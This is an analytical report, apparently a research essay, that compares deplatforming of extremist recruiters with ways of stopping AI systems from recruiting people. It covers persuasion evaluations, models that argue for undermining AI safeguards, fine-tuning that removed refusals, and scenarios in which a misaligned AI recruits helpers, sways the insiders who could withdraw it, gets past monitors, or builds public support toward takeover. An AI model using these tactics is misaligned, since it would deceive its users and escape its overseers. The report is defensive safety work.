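Removing extremist recruiters from an online platform usually shrinks their audience there, though the most committed followers often find them again. AI developers have far more control over a chatbot than any government has had over a human recruiter, because they can test the model before release, retrain it and withdraw it. They lose that control once people can download the model, and having control doesn't help if nobody at the company notices a problem.

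### Leaving the audience and the target alone

School lessons try to change the people a recruiter might approach, and checkpoints stop those who have already agreed. A government or company can also act against the recruiter or the channel he uses to reach people. In the hijacking example, the police could arrest the recruiter, or the company that runs the online chat group could delete it. If they acted early enough, the man would never hear the pitch, so nobody would need to change his mind or stop him at a checkpoint.

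### Islamic State on Telegram

By 2019 the messaging app Telegram was the main online outlet for propaganda from Islamic State, the jihadist group that had ruled parts of Syria and Iraq. Europol, the European Union's law enforcement agency, could flag material for Telegram to review but could not make the company delete it. In a joint operation with Europol that November, Telegram removed more than 5,000 accounts and bots in two days, up from the usual 200 to 300, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

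CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* compared the 2019 operation with an earlier one in October 2018, using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. The 2018 operation had only a modest effect. After the 2019 operation, jihadist posting on Telegram fell sharply and stayed low through the end of the study period. The table shows what happened to new channels.

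| | After October 2018 | After November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| New channels | 12 | 105 |
| Average lifespan | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts per day | 4.6 | 56.8 |

After the 2019 operation, supporters opened more channels and posted much faster. Multiplying the average lifespan by the average posting rate suggests that each new channel published about 800 posts before it disappeared, compared with 1,400 for those opened after the 2018 operation. Cutting a channel's life by 95% therefore cut its output by less than half. But followers now had to find a new channel every two weeks, and an official from Europol's internet unit told CTC, a terrorism research center at the US military academy, that nobody could be sure who was behind the new ones.

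CREST's researchers credit the 2019 result to coordinated, sustained pressure backed by police work. The choice of accounts probably mattered too, because the 2019 operation concentrated on the network that distributed the group's official propaganda. Telegram had disabled 3,276 accounts and bots on a single day in December 2018, a higher daily count than in the 2019 operation, but this caused much less disruption, according to the BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*.

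The group still reached many people. Gluck (2020) reports in *Islamic State Adjusts Strategy to Remain on Telegram* that a video from just before the operation had 37,000 views and one from two months later had more than 21,000. The videos were different, so the 43% drop is only a rough guide to how much reach the group lost. Some core accounts survived and slowly rebuilt the network. One channel that encouraged people to attack alone kept reappearing even though the man who had run it was in prison.

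Other supporters tried smaller apps such as TamTam and Hoop Messenger, but a pro-Islamic State technology group warned that TamTam might be Russian malware.

None of this evidence comes from a comparison group. Islamic State had lost its last territory in Syria that March, and its leader had died in a US raid less than a month before the operation. Those events could explain part of the fall in posting. They can't easily explain why new channels lasted only 14 days, so that short lifespan is the strongest sign that the removals themselves had an effect.

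### Hate groups on Facebook

A better-designed study comes from Facebook, which removed the core members of several hate organizations in six operations. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) followed 26,359 people who had regularly seen or responded to these members' posts. Because the operations happened at different times, the researchers could compare audiences that had lost their leaders with audiences that hadn't yet. The comparison is fairer because the timing depended on when investigators finished gathering evidence, not on how the audiences were behaving.

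Before the removals, the average person in these audiences saw 4.9 pieces of hateful content a day, and afterwards they saw almost half a piece less, a drop of about 10%. Part of the drop came from people seeing less hateful content from sources other than the banned organizations. Facebook removed only several hundred people each time, but the removals affected a much larger audience. The sample was a tenth of that audience, which implies that more than 260,000 people had been following those removed.

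The most engaged followers at first viewed and posted more hateful content than before the removals, which Thomas and Wahedi interpret as a backlash. Within two months, they too were viewing and posting less than before. An evaluator who studied only these followers and stopped after a few weeks would have concluded that the removals backfired.

Both researchers work for Meta, which owns Facebook, and the company doesn't share the individual data. They could also see only what people did on Facebook. They argue that if the most engaged followers had found the organizations elsewhere, they would have immediately become less active on Facebook. That inference is reasonable but indirect, since an angry follower could complain on Facebook while also joining a group on another site.

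### Followers who moved

Researchers who tracked people across several sites found more displacement. Parler, a social network popular with the American right, went offline in January 2021 after its hosting company dropped it. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* found that its users became more active on similar sites and their total activity on such sites didn't fall significantly. (Deplatforming means removing people or groups from an online service.) *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) found that people Twitter had banned were more likely to keep using Gettr, another alternative network, than Gettr users who still had Twitter accounts.

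The difference may depend on who has to find a new site. Facebook removed the leaders and left their audience surrounded by ordinary posts, so a casual follower who did nothing lost touch with the group. Parler's closure made everyone look for a new site, including people who might otherwise have drifted away.

A campaign against a hate forum repeatedly knocked it offline over several weeks, but the forum returned after the campaigners lost interest. According to a paper republished on HackerNoon as *How Hard Is It to Deplatform Online Hate Communities?*, activity fell by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half the core members stayed, and the publicity attracted newcomers who became increasingly abusive in their first weeks.

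Removal therefore seems to work best at cutting a recruiter off from people he hasn't yet won over, which is valuable because new recruits come from that group. But these studies measured posts, views and visits, not how many people joined a violent group or attacked anyone. Their evidence is about reach, much as the evidence for counter-narratives is about attitudes. A recruiter who needs only two or three committed helpers might manage without casual followers.

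### Changing the recruiter itself

When Telegram deletes a recruiter's account, he keeps his beliefs and skills and can open another account. An AI developer can change the chatbot itself, and the change applies to every conversation on its service.

OpenAI has already used several of these powers, though not against recruitment. In April 2025 it released, then withdrew, an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. That September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu describes both changes as part of what GPT-4o's supporters were protesting.

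A developer can also test a chatbot before releasing it. Researchers can easily put it through hundreds of practice conversations to see what it would say, which police can't do with a suspected extremist.

### Will models argue for harmful causes?

The most direct test is the Attempt to Persuade Eval from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues instructed AI models to persuade someone of a statement and recorded whether the models tried. A second model played the person, who started out disagreeing, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The simulated listener let the researchers cover topics that would be unethical to test on people.

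The test has 600 statements in six groups, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories to plainly harmful acts such as mass murder and human trafficking. In one conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to talk a reluctant user into joining Islamic State. OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to persuade people toward the harmful acts in 59 of 100 cases, but it refused every time the researchers directly asked for help with the same acts. Its safety training had apparently taught it to refuse to assist with a crime, but not to refuse to argue for one.

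The result doesn't depend much on the judge. In the main test, GPT-4o played the persuader, the listener and the judge, which could have distorted the score. When other models played the listener and the judge, the share of attempts ranged from 56% to 74%. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 84% of a sample of messages.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. The table shows how often models tried to persuade someone toward a harmful act.

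| Company | Model tested in 2025 | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 59% | GPT-5.1: near zero |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near zero |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: nearly always |

The comparison somewhat overstates OpenAI's progress, because two of its other models, o3 and o4-mini, already refused almost every harmful request in 2025. Still, the newer results show that a company can train a leading model not to argue for atrocities. They also show that progress can reverse. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that FAR.AI told Google about the earlier results and that Google began working on a fix for future models. Gemini 3 Pro then did much worse than the model before it.

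Gemini attempted harmful persuasion in about 90% of cases when set to reason briefly and in about 25% when set to reason at length. Companies have released newer models since, so the ranking may have changed.

The improvement was smallest on the topic closest to AI-driven recruitment, which is whether a model will argue for undermining human control of AI, including its own safeguards. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests on this topic and on conspiracy theories. Some arguments for giving AI more freedom are ordinary political opinions, so a model shouldn't necessarily refuse them all. But a developer that tested only for incitement to violence would miss a model willing to talk its users into removing its restrictions.

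The researchers told each model to persuade, so the evaluation measures obedience. It is therefore a good test of whether a terrorist group could use a chatbot as a recruiter. It reveals much less about a misaligned AI, which might refuse every instruction to persuade and still recruit people for reasons of its own. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model could spend a long time building a user's trust, and that their test wouldn't detect this.

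*Cui Bono*, a forum post, adapts the test to look for persuasion that nobody requested. It places GPT-4o in 20 scenarios about AI safety research and records whether the model steers the user toward the less safe choice. It also varies whether the model has cues that the conversation is a test. That matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects such cues would pass any evaluation that contained them.

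### Banning accounts

If a person is directing the AI, the company can close that person's account, as OpenAI did with the Russian operators who ran a front research center in Latin America. A ban is the AI measure most like Telegram's removals, and it probably has the same weakness, since a banned user can try another company's model. Researchers have tracked people who moved from Twitter to Gettr, but no public study seems to have tracked users banned by AI companies.

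Account bans make less sense when nobody is directing the AI. If a chatbot is recruiting its own users, closing their accounts would end the contact, but the company would first have to find everyone the chatbot had approached. Retraining or withdrawing the model would affect all of them without that search.

### Withdrawing a model people love

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o is the best available evidence on how withdrawing a model works when users are attached to it. The company restored the model within days of first removing it, and took 190 days in all to retire it from ChatGPT.

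OpenAI (2026) said that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that by the time it announced the model's retirement, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is still several hundred thousand people. Protest posts peaked around the retirement and then gradually declined, and OpenAI didn't bring the model back to ChatGPT.

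Few protesters were looking for a substitute. Wu found that only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. But Lai cites research that found some users of Soulmate, a companion app, tried to recreate their companion's personality on another service when the app closed.

The protests also influenced later models. OpenAI said users' feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have better "personality" and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Such changes are normal in product design, but if OpenAI had withdrawn the earlier model because it won people over too well, giving its replacement the same charm could have recreated the problem.

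*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that users' attachment to a model makes later safety changes politically or commercially difficult, so the time to control a model's behavior is before many people become attached. The GPT-4o case gives this limited support, because OpenAI was retiring an old product rather than responding to an emergency. A company with evidence that its model was recruiting people would have a stronger reason to ignore the protests. It would also have to cut off access more completely than OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, some business customers kept GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until April 2026, and software developers could still reach it through the company's programming interface.

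### Models anyone can download

All these measures depend on the developer running the model. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer can't monitor those copies, retrain them or switch them off. If the developer finds a problem later, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to use it.

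Downloadable models aren't far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long they take to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

These scores measure general ability, and persuasiveness may not follow them exactly. If it does, safeguards that exist only on closed models would delay a determined user by three or four months. For some purposes the delay is already over, because today's best downloadable models are well ahead of GPT-4o, whose users built websites for its personas. A developer could probably give one of these models a similar personality and publish it.

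Safety training before release offers some protection, but people who have the weights can change it. Even without the weights, Kowal and colleagues removed almost all of GPT-4o's refusals to argue for harmful acts by training it further through a service OpenAI offered to customers. Some downloadable models have few refusals to remove. In *Reproducing FAR.AI's Study on LLMs*, Begmuratov ran part of the persuasion test on four of them, and they argued for conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time.

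A developer can also weaken a dangerous ability before publishing the weights. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI measured the model's skill at writing working cyberattacks and deliberately reduced it. Persuasion would probably be harder to reduce, because a persuasive model mostly needs to know facts and explain them well, and users want both.

Companies that rent out computing power could also refuse customers who use it to recruit people, much as Parler's host dropped Parler. The Kimi model that preceded K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people would have to rent servers to run a model like it. But the companies would have to know what their customers were doing, and people can run smaller models without renting servers.

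### Recruitment that nobody notices

Europol's internet unit began with propaganda that anyone could see. The official who spoke to CTC said the unit has no access to closed information, which national police must request through legal channels. A chatbot can recruit people privately without publishing propaganda, so friends, journalists and researchers would have nothing to flag. Often only the user and the company could see the conversation, or only the user if the model ran on their own computer.

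The number of conversations a model has is partly an advantage for its developer. Suppose the developer's monitoring software catches only one recruitment attempt in 100. If the model tries to recruit 300 people, the software has a 95% chance of catching at least one attempt. One confirmed case could be enough for the developer to retrain or withdraw the model everywhere, whereas catching one human recruiter leaves the others at work.

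That calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught, but if the model never made threats, software that looks for threats would miss all 300. People who fear that the company is reading their private conversations may also stop confiding in the chatbot about things unrelated to recruitment.

A developer may also see a warning and release the model anyway. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google recorded that the model was more inclined to manipulate people than earlier models. Google said it had seen no evidence that this made the model better at manipulation. FAR.AI replied that the average effect on people's beliefs had risen markedly, and that Google had tested too few people to tell whether the rise was real. Results this uncertain are weak evidence that the model was safe.

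The people who decide whether to retrain or withdraw a model may also be its most frequent users. If they have come to trust its advice, they might ask it whether an alarm is worth worrying about. The recruiter would then be influencing the insiders who can shut it down, so someone who doesn't rely on the model would need to take part in the decision.

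## Which lessons carry over to AI?

Point defenses should work best when an AI system needs a helper to get through one of a few guarded steps, such as copying files from a secure server. They help less when the AI can choose among thousands of unguarded routes. When the harm comes from large numbers of people freely voting, lobbying or handing over decisions, there may be nothing to guard, and defenders would have to rely mostly on diffuse defenses.

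### A model with four factors

Suppose an AI system wants someone to carry a dangerous sample out of a laboratory. The number of times it can expect to succeed is:

S = N × p × q × b

The values in this table are invented.

| Factor | Meaning | Value | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | People the AI approaches | 1,000,000 | Limits on accounts, withdrawing the model |
| p | Share who become willing | 1 in 10,000 | Diffuse defenses, retraining the model |
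| q | Share of willing people who have access | 1 in 100 | Giving fewer people access |
| b | Chance of getting past the point defense | 0.5 | Searches, a two-person rule |

A million conversations make 100 people willing. One of them has access and an even chance of getting the sample out, so S is 0.5. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−S), or about 39%. The next table shows what happens when defenders or the AI change something.

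| Change | S | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 39% |
| Lessons halve p | 0.25 | 22% |
| Lessons halve p, and the AI doubles N | 0.5 | 39% |
| A better guard cuts b to 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% |
| A better guard, but the AI approaches ten times as many people | 0.5 | 39% |
| A better guard, but the AI finds a laboratory with no guard | 1 | 63% |

In the formula, halving b helps exactly as much as halving p, and the AI can undo either by approaching twice as many people. Guards have the advantage because they can sometimes make much larger cuts. Security keys made the passwords stolen at Cloudflare useless, while phishing training in San Diego barely reduced clicks on phishing links. The one comparably large result in counter-radicalization, from the home-support program in East Africa, comes from a weak study.

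An AI system also can't raise N forever. In the example, about 10,000 of the people it approaches have access. If nobody else handles such samples, approaching more strangers won't help, and anything that makes those 10,000 people harder to recruit is a lasting gain. Staff support at sensitive sites may therefore be worth paying for even if lessons for the general public achieve little.

An AI that approaches more people is also more likely to be exposed. Suppose one in a million of the people it approaches reports it convincingly enough for its developer to withdraw it. The chance of exposure is then 63% after a million approaches and 86% after two million. As the AI approaches more people, teaching them to refuse therefore becomes less useful and teaching them to report it becomes more useful.

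### How AI changes the conditions

Seven conditions affect how well the lessons of counter-terrorism apply.

| Condition | What AI changes | Case for point defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of recruits | Believers may stay rare, but paid helpers are easy to find | Stronger |
| People approached | Possibly millions | Stronger |
| Cost per approach | Cents for a popular chatbot, dollars for an unknown one | Stronger for popular chatbots |
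| Speed of adaptation | The AI can learn from every refusal | Weaker if a guard must recognize a trick |
| Routes to harm | Many errands pass no checkpoint | Weaker |
| Final act | Often online instead of physical | Weaker unless someone controls the system |
| Helpers needed | Anywhere from one to millions | Stronger for one, weaker for many |

Future attackers are so rare that Prevent struggles to identify them, but people who will do a questionable errand for money are not rare. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* describes a RentAHuman listing that offered $60 for help with one-time passcodes, the temporary codes that protect online accounts. It drew 79 applications, and a listing for creating Gmail accounts in bulk drew 87. Some people may not have understood what the jobs were for, and most applicants probably had no unusual beliefs for a teacher to notice. An email company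 can limit bulk sign-ups without knowing anything about the applicants.

Running a chatbot conversation costs very little, but getting people to join one is expensive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that about $200 of social media ads inviting people to talk to a political chatbot produced 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents for computing. A second ad offered people $1 to chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 said at least two things to the chatbot.

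The researchers estimated that a chatbot could win a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video ads. But they assumed that the chatbot would be as effective in real life as in their experiment, while the ads would keep only 1% of their effect. That 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. At the experts' median guess of 14%, the ads would cost about $7 a vote.

An unknown AI system that has to buy an audience therefore has no clear cost advantage over ordinary advertising. At these prices, another million conversations would cost it about $3.7 million. A chatbot that people already use could hold as many for about $50,000 in computing. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, eight persuasion strategies produced fairly similar results, from 16 to 24 extra signatures per 100 people, and the researchers suspect that getting people's attention is the main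 obstacle. If so, identity checks on social media accounts could be a useful point defense at the contact step, though they wouldn't affect a chatbot whose users come to it.

**Speed of adaptation.** Terrorists took decades to find the weakness in airport screening that they used on September 11, but an AI system that holds thousands of conversations at once might find a weakness in a defense within days. Filters that look for particular words would be the most vulnerable, because a recruiter can rephrase a request. Rephrasing doesn't defeat security keys, which don't evaluate what anyone writes. Lessons that describe specific tricks would also go out of date quickly, and a school system may take years to revise them.

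**Routes to harm.** Hijackers have to pass a shared checkpoint, but people who help an AI system may never have to, especially if it divides a crime into innocent-looking tasks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that someone who did one of these tasks without knowing about the crime might not be legally guilty. The threat of prison therefore wouldn't deter them. A guard would help most where the pieces have to come together, but that could be a private place, such as a garage. Guarding one route may also lead the AI to try another.

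Guards have an advantage against physical acts because somebody has to show up. In *Teleoperated Humans*, Kaufman (2026) expects AI in the near future to affect the physical world more by telling people what to do than by controlling robots, since many things that are hard for robots are easy for people.

It is hard to tell how often this happens already. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Hungarian artist trying out RentAHuman paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that people post most of the listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) looked at 779 tasks, nearly all from RentAHuman, and found 676 labeled as posted by a human and 72 labeled as posted by an agent or bot. These labels may be unreliable, since in February the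 site's data marked the poster as human for 300 of 303 listings, even though about a third had come through channels built for software.

**One helper or many.** The theft in the laboratory example needs one helper and has a 39% chance of success. If it needed two, the chance would be 9%, and halving p would lower that to less than 3%. Halving p removes less than half the risk when one helper is enough, but more than two-thirds when the plan needs two. Diffuse defenses therefore become more valuable as a plan needs more people, at least while those people decide independently. The effect would be weaker if a persuader had a single method that worked on a whole workplace.

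### Harms with no doorway

Some harms require so many people that no guard could stop each person individually. Suppose a candidate leads by 80,000 votes and an AI system talks to a million of her supporters. If 5% switch to her opponent, she loses 50,000 votes and he gains 50,000, so the gap changes by 100,000 and she loses the election. If the share who switch is halved, the gap changes by only 50,000 and she still wins.

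In this case, defenders can work only on p. Every voter has access to a ballot, and officials at a polling station can't turn someone away because a chatbot changed his mind. The AI may also have reached everyone it can, in which case it couldn't make up for a lower p by talking to more people. Judging by the persuasion experiments, a 5% switch would be hard to achieve in a presidential race but might be realistic on an issue that few voters have thought about.

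The forum post *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a slower version, in which an AI system can shape beliefs on a large scale but can't seize infrastructure without a serious risk of detection and shutdown. Such a system would do best to build broad public support first and pursue its own goals more directly later. The post doesn't claim that its exact scenarios are the most likely ones. The campaign to save GPT-4o shows that users will defend a model even without such a plan.

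Lobbying is somewhat easier to guard against. A government can make lobbyists register and name their clients, but registration won't reveal that a legislator's own chatbot suggested the amendment he is proposing. A gradual handover of authority is harder still to guard against. A ministry might let an AI system draft its decisions, then recommend them, and then make the routine ones. Each step saves time, and there may never be an obvious moment to refuse. The ministry could create one by reserving some decisions for people, but this offers little protection if officials approve whatever the AI recommends.

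The case for diffuse defenses is strongest here mainly because there are few alternatives. Teaching people to spot false claims during a conversation may be difficult. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether listeners thought the persuader had lied. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to help either. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself to people as a human or as an AI.

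Making sure that people hear from several independent sources may be more useful. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Voters who use chatbots from competing companies would be less exposed to any one company's choices, or to one model's hidden goal. This is a guess, because nobody has shown that the effects of competing chatbots cancel each other out, and the chatbots could all lean the same way.

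### What if AI needs few people?

Protecting people from recruitment would matter less if a powerful AI could do without them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that someone who wants to seize power today has to win over soldiers and officials, who may refuse. With advanced enough AI, it argues, a head of state or company executive could replace them with systems that are loyal, perhaps secretly, to one person. A misaligned AI might similarly replace them with systems loyal to itself.

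Forethought describes AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, including robots that can fully replace human soldiers. Replacing all human labor is even harder. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as systems with their own factories, mines, chip plants and robots, which could keep growing without human work. AI Impacts, another research group, points out that AI depends on power plants that people run and spare parts that people help make.

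But an AI system can depend on human labor without recruiting anyone. A power plant engineer keeps its servers running by doing her normal job, even if she has never heard of it. People can use this dependence to resist only if they notice the danger and agree to stop working, so the dependence is weak evidence that an AI would need to win people over.

If AI comes to need few supporters, lessons, mentors, staff vetting and metal detectors will become less useful, because they only work on people. Defenses that check an action, regardless of who or what attempts it, would still work. For example, a server that requires two separate approvals to release files can stop software as well as an employee, as long as the same AI doesn't control both approvals.

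Soldiers who might refuse an illegal order are also a kind of diffuse defense that already exists. An army that replaced them with obedient machines would lose that defense. Keeping people in some military and government posts would preserve their ability to refuse, even where machines could do the work more cheaply.

### What AI companies can do

AI companies have the most to lose from a single recruit, since one employee might be able to copy a model or turn off its monitoring. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers a misaligned system that works inside the company developing it and tries to sway employees' decisions. It argues that even a modest chance of success deserves serious attention, because the result could be catastrophic.

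Companies should require approval for such steps from a second person who is chosen at short notice from another department and doesn't ask the model for advice. The employees who spend the most time talking to a new model shouldn't decide whether to release it. The evidence for these rules comes from case studies and arithmetic, because nobody has run a trial. A company could test them by having someone try to talk employees into approving a harmless but forbidden change, then counting how many attempts succeed and how many employees report them. Managers shouldn't know the date of the test, because they could warn their staff, as managers did at Y-12.

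Security keys have better evidence, from Google and Cloudflare. The weak point is now the procedure for issuing new credentials, so the most useful test is a fake call asking the help desk to replace a lost key.

Before releasing a model, companies should also measure whether it can get people to act. Testing whether it changes people's opinions isn't enough, because in the petition experiments a model's effect on opinions didn't predict its effect on signatures. Counting manipulative tactics isn't enough either, since Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used them didn't reliably predict whether it succeeded.

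Their method is a reasonable starting point. After talking to the model, participants choose whether to make two commitments, one involving money, so the test measures behavior as well as belief. Results differed between countries, so a company would need to run the test in more than one. It should also extend the conversations over several weeks, which would be closer to how people use a companion chatbot. Companies could evaluate the test by checking whether models that score worse before release later cause more confirmed incidents.

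### What governments can do

Governments should fund safeguards first where there are only a few ways to cause serious harm, as with dangerous biological samples or the control of weapons. This recommendation is based mainly on the record of airport screening. Inspectors can test a safeguard by trying to get past it, but they should also monitor similar sites without one. If attempts increase there, the AI may have switched targets.

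Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It also wants AI companies to check their models for secret loyalties and to have security that even senior executives can't override. These recommendations are based on argument and the history of coups, not on trials. An army could test some of them in exercises where a commander gives an illegal order and observers record which systems refuse. A system with a secret loyalty might behave well if it recognized that it was being tested, so passing would be weak evidence of safety.

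Public lessons about AI recruitment are worth trying on a small scale. One experiment supports warning people before someone tries to persuade them, but phishing training has had poor results, so expectations should be low. The lessons should mainly teach people to report suspicious requests. A government could introduce them first in randomly chosen colleges. With the colleges' permission, a test account could then ask students to do a harmless but suspicious errand. If students who had the lessons are no more likely than other students to report the request, the government should stop paying for the lessons.

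A referral program for people with strange beliefs about chatbots would be a mistake. It would have Prevent's base-rate problem, because chatbots have millions of users and perhaps very few are dangerous. It could also make lonely people afraid to talk about a chatbot they depend on, and it would miss people who help an AI for pay or without knowing it. Helping people who ask for help has fewer of these problems, and a trial could measure whether they spend less time with the chatbot or do fewer favors for it.

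### What hiring sites and social platforms can do

Sites where AI agents can hire people should screen listings before workers see them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* tested seven simple rules, such as flagging requests to move the conversation to another app, on 303 RentAHuman listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, and only one was a false alarm. But the researchers wrote the rules after deciding which listings were abusive, which makes a good result easier to get. A fair test would apply the same rules to new listings that different people had judged.

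Sites could also look for connections among jobs from the same account, payment source or address, to catch crimes that an agent has divided into innocent tasks. This idea is supported only by reasoning about the threat, but it is easy to test. A site could post sets of harmless tasks that fit together into a pretend plot, spread each set across several accounts, and count how many sets its filters connect.

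Workers should also be able to see whether a person or software posted a job, based on how the request reached the site rather than on what the poster claims. The main reason is that the labels on RentAHuman are unreliable, though nobody knows whether workers would act on better ones. The site could show this information to a random half of its workers and compare how often each half turns down or reports suspicious jobs. It should also share what it learns with competing sites, because a poster banned from one site can try another.
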